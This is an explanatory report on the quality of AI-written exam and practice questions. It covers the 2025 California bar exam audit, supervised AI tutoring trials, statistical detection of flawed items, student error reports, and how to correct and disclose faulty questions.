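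### The California bar exam of February 2025

The State Bar of California rushed its review of a new set of questions for its February 2025 lawyer licensing exam, a much more important test than a practice quiz. About 4,200 people took the exam. Half of the score came from 200 multiple-choice questions, and a firm had drafted 29 of them with AI. After widespread technical failures during the exam, the state legislature ordered an audit, and the California State Auditor published the results in July 2026.

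The State Bar had always bought its multiple-choice questions from the NCBE, which does not allow remote exams. To save money, the State Bar wanted to let people take the exam at home, so it needed new questions. In August 2024 it signed a contract with Kaplan, a test-preparation company, which left six months to write and check them. It also planned to reuse questions from its own exam for first-year law students.

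In October, staff realised that the reused questions did not cover all the necessary topics. They assumed that Kaplan had no time to write more, so they asked ACS Ventures, the firm that analysed the State Bar's exam statistics, to write the missing questions. The firm used AI, as it had when drafting questions for a trial exam that November. The auditor calls the software open-source, but the Daily Journal, a legal newspaper, reported that it was ChatGPT.

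#### How the State Bar checked the questions

ACS Ventures ran panels of law teachers and recently licensed lawyers, who reviewed the questions without knowing who had written them. Hiding the source was good practice, but the State Bar had no written criteria for choosing the 17 panellists, and staff found many of them through their own contacts.

One legal expert had to check all 200 questions, while the National Conference of Bar Examiners uses 14 people for the same job. The expert did not check 23 of them before the exam was put together. These had performed best in the November trial, and the State Bar left them unedited to preserve their statistics. It had no time to pretest 165 of the 200 questions.

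Twelve days before the exam, the State Bar asked the same expert for a final review of the whole set. The expert found that 60 questions needed small corrections and that six more might be legally inaccurate. By then staff had printed the papers and uploaded the questions, so test takers got all 66 unchanged. The State Bar later decided not to score the six doubtful ones.

The expert had approved four of those six questions in an earlier review. The expert may have missed the faults the first time, or a later edit may have introduced them. Either way, no second reviewer had checked the questions. The other two were among the 23 that had skipped expert review because they did well in the trial. A trial run can't replace an expert, because a question can separate strong from weak candidates well even if it is legally wrong.

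#### How the AI-written questions performed

After the exam, ACS Ventures calculated how test takers had done on each question. It flagged 40 of the 200 for performance issues:

| Source of the questions | On the exam | Flagged for performance issues | Removed from scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACS Ventures, using AI | 29 | 13 (45%) | 6 (21%) |
| Kaplan | 117 | 19 (16%) | 17 (15%) |
| Reused from the first-year exam | 54 | 8 (15%) | 6 (11%) |

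A question can be flagged for performance issues even if its answer is correct. Of the 40 flagged questions, 23 failed to separate stronger test takers from weaker ones, 14 were too hard, nine were too easy and 12 had wrong options that hardly anyone chose. Some had more than one problem. The State Bar still scored 19 of the flagged questions, partly because it needed them to cover the subjects. The closest figure to an error rate is 3%, based on six possible legal errors among all 200 questions, and it depends on the judgement of one expert working in a hurry.

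Only 29 of the 200 questions were written by AI, but the gap in flagged questions is too large to put down to chance. The 95% interval for the share of AI-written questions flagged is 28% to 62%, well above the 16% for the others. The State Bar removed six of the 29 AI-written questions and 23 of the other 171, a difference that could easily arise by chance.

Differences in expertise and review, rather than AI, may explain the gap. The firm's staff were specialists in testing, and ABA Journal quoted Mary Basick, an assistant dean at the University of California, Irvine School of Law, objecting that they were not lawyers. Kaplan's questions also went back to Kaplan for revision and then to the expert again, a step the audit describes only for those questions. Haste is a less convincing explanation, because Kaplan was rushed too, with 142 questions due on 1 December. Eleven of the AI-written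 questions had done well in the November trial, which should have helped their results.

ACS Ventures wrote some of the questions, ran the panels that reviewed them, analysed their results and helped choose which ones to drop. The auditor warned that this made it appear that the firm had influenced every stage. But this conflict of interest does not explain the gap either. The firm's own analysis showed its questions doing worst, and any bias in its favour would have made the gap look smaller than it was.

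#### What the State Bar did not disclose

The State Bar did not tell test takers about the AI-written questions. Staff did not tell the executive director or the governing board either, and nobody who still works there can say who made the decision. GovTech reported that the State Bar revealed the use of AI in a news release in April 2025, nearly two months after the exam. Basick called the lack of transparency "an egregious breach of trust", while the State Bar said it had confidence in the questions.

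On 2 May, the California Supreme Court approved the State Bar's scoring plan but said it remained concerned about the undisclosed use of AI, according to Bloomberg Tax's *California Justices Accept Bar Exam Scoring Despite AI News* (2025). It also ordered the State Bar to return to the NCBE's questions for the July exam. Adjustments for the technical failures raised the pass rate from about 36% to about 65%, so the pass rate doesn't show how good the questions were.

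The remote exam did not save money. It cost $5.1 million, and refunds and fee waivers cost the State Bar at least another $4 million in revenue. Most of that loss came from crashes and other failures in running the exam, so it can't be used to estimate what bad questions cost.

The State Bar has since written down the qualifications panellists need, planned to recruit three experts per subject, and required its board to approve any use of AI in drafting questions. The auditor also recommended separating contractors' responsibilities for writing, checking and scoring.

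The auditor concluded that using AI to develop questions was "not inherently problematic". In October 2024, about four months before the exam, the state's supreme court had recommended that the State Bar look into using AI to make testing cheaper and more reliable. The auditor criticized the State Bar for making the change without a structured process, without telling its own leaders, and without quality requirements in the firm's contract. Practice-question companies can make the same mistakes and are seldom audited.

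### Questions written for one student

A company can afford to review a question bank because many students share the cost. If review costs $6 per question, a bank of 1,000 questions costs $6,000 to review, or $1.20 per student if 5,000 students use it. When a model writes questions on the spot for one student, no other students share the cost of review. Reviewing 50 of those questions at the same rate would cost $300 for that student.

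Review would also take too long. The student would wait an average of nine minutes for each question while a reviewer checked three drafts. A reviewer would have to be available whenever the student wanted to practise, and would spend most of the session checking drafts.

People can approve a model's output live when the messages are short and the tutors are already on duty. In the British trial that Christodoulou discusses, Google's LearnLM, a model trained for teaching, drafted chat messages to students on Eedi's mathematics platform. Tutors had to approve, edit or replace every message before a student saw it (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025, *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*).

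The trial ran for seven weeks in 2025 with 165 students aged 13 to 15. The researchers randomly assigned 91 students to receive pre-written hints after a mistake and 74 to receive tutoring. They then randomly assigned each tutoring session to a human tutor alone or to LearnLM with a human supervisor. The 17 tutors were all qualified teachers.

LearnLM drafted 3,617 messages. Tutors approved 74.4% of them unchanged and another 2% after changing one or two characters, usually to remove an emoji. They most often changed messages because the model kept asking questions after students had lost patience.

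The 0.14% error rate Christodoulou uses comes from five factual errors that the tutors found in the 926 messages they had edited or replaced. The 2,691 messages they had approved unchanged could contain errors they missed, so 0.14% is probably a minimum.

The task was also easier than writing a question. Eedi supplied the questions, and the model was given the student's wrong answer and an explanation of the misunderstanding behind it. A model that writes its own question has to get all of that right itself.

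Students succeeded on the first question of the next topic 66.2% of the time after a session with supervised LearnLM, 60.7% after a session with a human tutor alone and 56.2% after a hint. The 5.5-point gap between the two kinds of tutoring has a 95% interval from −1.4 to +12.4 points, so supervised LearnLM was probably at least as good as a human tutor, but the trial does not establish that it was better.

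The researchers did not rigorously measure how many students one tutor could supervise. However, 82.4% of tutors chose support for several students at once as the most useful feature, and the results of an informal test after the trial were consistent with this. The tutors were on call only during mathematics lessons, and each class used the platform for one hour a week, so this arrangement would not help a student who wants practice questions in another subject or outside lesson time.

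An app can personalize practice without generating questions live, either by choosing reviewed questions to suit each student or by putting new numbers into a template that a person has checked. If a company does generate questions live, it has to rely on machine checks, and its reviewers can only examine a sample afterwards to estimate how many faulty questions students are getting.

### Who should write the questions

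Educators disagree about whether AI should write tests. In their Education Week opinion essay *You Can Use AI to Create Assessments in a Snap. You Shouldn't*, Cipriano, Huggins-Manley and Lu (2026) give five reasons for caution about using AI to build, score or interpret tests. Two weeks earlier, in Tes' *How I use AI to build better assessments* (2026), the mathematics teacher Shabih Bashir had recommended AI as a help, writing that past exam papers and examiners' notes are invaluable for guiding students but slow to find.

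The two positions are partly compatible. A teacher who uses AI to work with past papers starts from questions that an exam board has already reviewed, which is much safer than asking a model for new ones. Tech & Learning's *Using Generative AI to Support Assessment Without Letting It Grade Student Work* falls between the two. It recommends using AI to draft questions and to write distractors that match common misconceptions, but expects teachers to review every item for accuracy.

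This compromise works only if teachers do the reviewing, and a trial in Turkey gives some reason to doubt that they all will. Barshay (2026), in *Teachers save time with AI. Their students may pay the price*, reports that Alp Sungu, Angela Duckworth and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania randomly assigned 193 teachers in a private school chain either to receive a ChatGPT-based assistant or to teach as usual. Over ten weeks in 2025, the teachers with the assistant used it mainly for lecture notes, assignments and exams.

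Average achievement did not change among the more than 2,800 students, but students found classes less interesting and enjoyable when their teacher had the assistant. For teachers whose students had lower marks before the trial, student achievement on external exams fell. Sungu suspects that stronger teachers revise the output, while weaker teachers are more likely to use it as it is.

Sungu's explanation is a guess. The researchers did not observe lessons or examine the material, so faulty questions may have had nothing to do with the result. Teachers in the comparison group could also use other AI tools. If the guess is right, though, unreviewed questions will be most common in the classes where students can least rely on the teacher to correct them.

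Schools can reduce that risk by having teachers share the reviewing. If four physics teachers each review a quarter of the term's questions and then check the ones their colleagues accepted, every accepted question gets two readers, and the less experienced teachers don't have to judge alone. Each review also benefits more students, since all the classes can use the same questions.

Teachers can also write the stem and work out the key themselves, since that is the hardest part to check, and ask the model only for distractors. They then mainly need to check that none of the distractors is also correct, which is usually much quicker than solving a question that someone else wrote.

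## Finding and correcting faulty questions after release

Some faulty questions get past every check and reach students. The company can then learn from students' answers and complaints, but it also has to undo the harm the questions have already done.

### Signs of a fault in students' answers

The table below gives invented responses from 200 students to the physics problem, in an app that wrongly marks 561 metres as correct. The columns split the students into a stronger and a weaker half by their scores on other questions.

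| Option | Stronger 100 | Weaker 100 | All 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 379.5 metres (correct) | 82 | 41 | 123 |
| 561 metres (the app's key) | 8 | 34 | 42 |
| 198 metres | 4 | 13 | 17 |
| 181.5 metres | 6 | 12 | 18 |

Only 21% of the students chose the key, and almost three times as many chose 379.5 metres. The stronger students chose the key less often than the weaker ones, so the question's discrimination is negative. When most of the stronger students agree on an option other than the key, the key is probably wrong. A low success rate alone could mean that the question is hard, and a popular wrong option could reflect a common misconception.

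A second correct option is harder to spot. In the Vietnamese question with two equations for the same plane, 46% of stronger students might choose option A and 44% option C, compared with 25% and 23% of weaker students. About 36% of all students would choose A, the keyed answer, and it would separate strong students from weak ones in the normal way. The clue is that stronger students would also choose C more often than weaker students, although they should avoid it if it is wrong.

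Many students must answer a question before this clue is reliable. With 200 students, the gap of 21 percentage points between stronger and weaker students on option C is about three times its standard error. With 30, the same gap would be little more than one standard error and could easily be due to chance.

### Six years of medical exams

Srisomsak, Sitticharoon and colleagues (2025), in *Detection of flawed multiple-choice questions in preclinical medical education*, tested how well signs of a flawed question work at a medical school in Bangkok. Between 2017 and 2022, staff corrected 81 of 14,238 exam questions, or 0.6%. In 38 of them, more than one option was correct, and in 33 the answer key was wrong. Staff gave every student the mark on six others and removed the remaining four. A quarter of the 236 exams had at least one corrected question.

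The school's software flagged a question if fewer than 25% of students chose the key or if the point-biserial correlation was negative. This correlation measures discrimination by comparing the exam scores of students who got the question right with those of students who got it wrong:

r = (M₁ − M₀) / SD × √(p(1 − p))

M₁ and M₀ are the two groups' average scores, SD is the standard deviation of all scores, and p is the share who got the question right. If the 42 students who chose 561 metres averaged 60% on the whole test, the others averaged 69%, and the standard deviation was 14 points, r would be −0.26.

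Of the 77 corrected questions that had these statistics, the low success rate caught 62 and the negative correlation caught 39. Together they caught 66 and missed 11 (14%). Ten of the 11 had several correct options, like the plane question. Staff also looked at every question in which another option was about as popular as the key, or more popular, and asked the course director to decide.

The 0.6% is probably a minimum, because a fault that left no odd pattern in the answers could escape notice. Some sound questions also had slightly negative correlations, so automatically deleting every flagged question would remove them too. Someone who knows the subject still has to solve each flagged question.

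If a practice app repeats a question, a student who has learned that the "right" answer is 561 metres may choose it the second time, and the wrong key will appear to work better over time. The company should therefore count only first attempts. Apps that give harder questions to stronger students also need to compare students with others who saw the same question. According to *Intrinsic and Contextual Factors Impacting Student Ratings of Automatically Generated Questions*, researchers have rarely evaluated generated questions with student data from ordinary courses.

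### Questions that only one student answers

Methods that analyse many students' answers don't work for a question that a model writes for one student, because there is only one answer. If that student disagrees with the key, the student has usually made a mistake.

A company can check for wrong answer keys by pooling students' answers to all the questions generated from one prompt (the instructions given to the model). If a prompt has produced 400 questions for students who normally get 80% right, and 10% of the keys are wrong, the success rate will fall to about 73%. That drop is large enough to detect, but it could also mean that the questions are hard, and it doesn't show which 40 are faulty. If 2% of the keys are wrong, the rate will fall to about 78.5%, which is too small a drop to detect with 400 answers.

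A company that offers practice questions could save each one and have a stronger model solve it later without seeing the answer key. If the model's answer differs from the key, a reviewer can check the question, and the company can write to the student if there is an error. The correction would come too late to prevent the false mark, but it may still reach the student before the exam.

### The SAT question that three students reported

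Students can report faults that their answers don't reveal. On 1 May 1982, 300,000 students took an SAT that asked how many revolutions a circle makes when it rolls once around the outside of a circle with three times its radius. The choices were 3/2, 3, 6, 9/2 and 9.

The test's writers intended the answer to be 3, because B's circumference is three times A's. But as A rolls around B, its centre travels around a circle larger than B. If A has radius r, its centre stays 4r from the centre of B and travels 8πr. A turns once for every 2πr its centre moves, so it makes four revolutions. The options did not include 4.

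Three high-school students in New York, working separately, found the error, according to Education Week's *Students Outsmart S.A.T. Again* (1982). That is one report for every 100,000 test-takers, although others may have noticed and not reported it. Response data might not have exposed the error, because strong students who reasoned as the question writers did would have chosen 3, the keyed answer, making the key look right.

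In a similar later case, the answer key for a write-in mathematics question on the May 2019 SAT left out some correct answers. Compass Prep (2019), a tutoring company, estimated that about 400,000 students took the test. A Compass Prep tutor and student found the error while using a service that gives students their questions and answers after the test, according to Applerouth (2019), another test-preparation company.

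According to a handout on GeoGebra, a mathematics teaching site, two SAT errors were exposed in March 1981 because a New York law let test-takers obtain questions and keys. One SAT question from October 1980 asked which row of numbers contained the square of one integer and the cube of another. Math Lair's *Errors on the Mathematics Section of the SAT* recounts how a 17-year-old, Michael Galligan, saw that a second row also worked, because 4 is the square of −2. A practice app can give students the same chance to find errors by letting them reopen old questions with the key and explanation.

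### Getting more reports

To report a faulty question, a student has to notice the fault, trust their own answer over the key, and take the time to write. Learners rarely did so in the chatbot study by Li and colleagues, even when offered a small payment.

Even if few students report errors, a company can find a faulty question that many students answer. If 3,000 students solve the physics problem correctly and one in 100 complains about the mark, the company gets about 30 complaints. If only 24 students solve it, there is a 79% chance that nobody complains. So a company should not treat a lack of complaints about a little-used question as evidence that its answer key is right.

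Learners are unlikely to report some errors, however many people use the questions. Herklotz and colleagues found errors in 167 of GPT-4's 2,389 pieces of exam feedback (7%), although the model had been given the correct answers. Beginners would hardly notice the more convincing errors. In *Large Language Model-Enhanced Smart Tutor for Undergraduate Circuit Analysis* (2025), one of 66 student responses about an AI tutor mentioned errors in its feedback. Another student wrote that the tutor had rejected an answer identical to the one it gave as correct. The researchers had asked whether the feedback was useful, so some students may have seen errors and not mentioned them.

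A learner's error report has to identify the question to be useful. *Next-Gen Education* (2025) describes a survey of students who used AI-written course material and quizzes in two university courses. More than 35% in each course said they had never come across incorrect information. The researchers didn't ask the others for details, so they couldn't tell whether students had met the same few errors or many different ones. An app can avoid this problem with a button beside the explanation that sends the question, the student's answer and the answer key to a reviewer.

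Small rewards may also help. *An Online Tutor for Astronomy* (2015) describes a feedback form after each quiz and a little extra credit for students who found significant errors. StudyPulse, an Australian exam-preparation company, promises that a person reads every report of wrong AI output. This takes more time as the number of students grows, so the company needs a way to decide which reports to read first. It should start with complaints about questions that have a low success rate.

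### Withdrawing and re-marking

A company should withdraw a suspect question without waiting to confirm the fault, since the bank has thousands of others. How it should re-mark depends on the fault. If the key was wrong, the company can correct it and mark every answer again. If two options were correct, it can accept both. If no option was correct, it can leave the question out, as the College Board did with the circle question when it recalculated the mathematics scores. Some of those scores changed by up to 10 points on the 200-to-800 scale.

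Leaving a faulty question out of the score doesn't put every student back where they would have been. Students don't get back the time they spent on an impossible question, and their percentages can change. On a ten-question quiz, a student who scored 8 with a mark for the faulty question drops from 80% to 78% (7 out of 9), while one who scored 8 without it rises to 89% (8 out of 9).

In the physics example, correcting the key gives 123 students a mark and takes one away from 42. Taking marks away is harder to justify when the score has already affected a decision. In a practice app, the score matters less than how the software uses it. Many apps choose a student's next topic based on past answers, so the company also has to correct its records of those answers. Otherwise, students who solved the problem will keep getting extra work on acceleration, and students who forgot the ½ will move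 on.

The company should then look for related faults, which it can do only if it has stored the model, prompt, source text and date for every question. If an answer was wrong because the formula was missing its ½, code can run the correct formula on every acceleration problem in the bank within seconds. For a fault that code can't detect, reviewers can solve the other questions from the same prompt. At three minutes each, 60 questions take three hours. The corrected question also needs a full check.

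### Telling students

The 42 students who chose 561 metres most need to hear about the physics error, because the app told them they were right and they have no reason to complain. They need to know that the correct answer is 379.5 metres and that the formula includes a ½, and a new problem on the same formula would let them practise it. The 123 students who were right need to know that their method was sound. The other 35 chose different wrong answers and then saw a false explanation, so they need the correct explanation.

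Students should be told about an error directly and soon. In 2006, the College Board announced that a processing problem had lowered the scores of about 4,000 students on the previous October's SAT. It sent colleges a list of the affected applicants and asked them to review the files (Klein, 2006, *Processing Glitch on SAT Forces Rescoring of Some Tests*). *Board: 4,000 SAT Scores Wrong*, an Associated Press story published by Fox News, reported that some colleges had the letter on a Tuesday, while the e-mails to students were due on Thursday. The College Board also refunded the students' fees.

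One student learned of the College Board's SAT scoring error from Pomona College, where she had applied. "We're trusting them to take care of everything," she told the Los Angeles Times (*October SAT Scores Were False for 4,000 Students*). The error was the College Board's main failure, but she was also surprised that a college had told her about it first.

### Restoring trust

There is little research on how students react when a tutor or practice app admits a mistake. *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (2026) compares computer-science students who believed their tutor was a person with others who believed it was an AI. The two groups rated the feedback similarly, but the researchers could not rule out different reactions to mistakes. One participant attributed a marking error to the limits of AI memory, and another attributed one to ordinary human error. Two comments can't establish a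 pattern, and the researchers leave the question to future studies.

An older experiment on disappointing grades gives some idea of how much to explain. Kizilcec (2016), in *How Much Information?*, studied 103 learners in an online course whose classmates had graded their essays. Software then adjusted the grades for harsh and lenient markers. Each learner saw one of three explanations and answered questions that measured trust on a scale from 0 to 6:

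| What learners saw | Grade about as expected | Grade lower than expected |
|---|---|---|
| The grade only | 4.18 | 3.02 |
| The grade and how the software adjusted it | 3.70 | 3.72 |
| The same, plus each classmate's grade and the adjustments | 3.89 | 2.77 |

A short explanation of the grading procedure removed the gap in trust between satisfied and disappointed learners, but adding figures brought it back. However, the grades were not known to be wrong, and the explanation presented the procedure as fair. A company that used a wrong answer key has to admit that its procedure failed, and that admission may not have the same effect.

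Trust may also depend on who makes the correction. In *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (Sen and Lee, 2026), 120 adults chatted with a friendly chatbot called Drew, which made a false health claim, such as that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. They later received a correction from a web page, an "expert" chatbot, or Drew. All three reduced belief in the claim about equally, but participants rated Drew's trustworthiness at 5.59 out of 7 when Drew made the correction, compared with 4.76 when the web page did and 4.79 when the expert did.

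Sen and Lee conclude that self-correction avoided damage to Drew's credibility, but they measured credibility only after the correction and had no group without an error. Their result supports only the claim that people trusted Drew more when it corrected itself than when someone else did. Their participants had also just spent several minutes in small talk with Drew, and students have no such interaction with an answer key. Still, as with the students who chose 561 metres, the correction came without a complaint. The study therefore gives a company some reason to put the notice inside the app as well as on its website.

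Ammari, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT*, analysed 10,536 messages from 36 undergraduates and found that an apology from ChatGPT was the strongest predictor of greater use the following week. The apologies may not have caused the greater use, because ChatGPT usually apologises after a user objects, and students who object may already be more committed users.

Experiments with robots suggest that apologies alone do little to restore trust. *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust* (Hindi, 2025) describes an analysis of 22 studies with 3,763 participants. Apologies and explanations worked best, but the overall effect was so small that Connor Esterwood, who led the analysis, called it "not practically meaningful". The World Economic Forum (2023) describes an earlier experiment in which no apology, denial, explanation or promise fully restored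 trust after a robot had made three mistakes. Other research cited by Sen and Lee found that trust could rise above its starting level when a system had visibly improved. For a practice app, that would mean telling students which questions the company has withdrawn and what it now checks.

If a company apologizes persuasively for a faulty question without fixing the prompt that produced it, students could become less alert to the next wrong answer key, as they could with a misleading "verified" label. Warning of further errors too may be safer, but students may not respond by checking elsewhere. In a Tokyo school, Nagashima and colleagues told some seventh-graders that a mathematics tutor could make mistakes and told others only to read its messages carefully. The warned students asked the tutor for more hints (1.09 per step, compared with 0.75) and made about as many errors as the others.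 A correction notice should therefore link to the relevant textbook page or name a teacher who can help.
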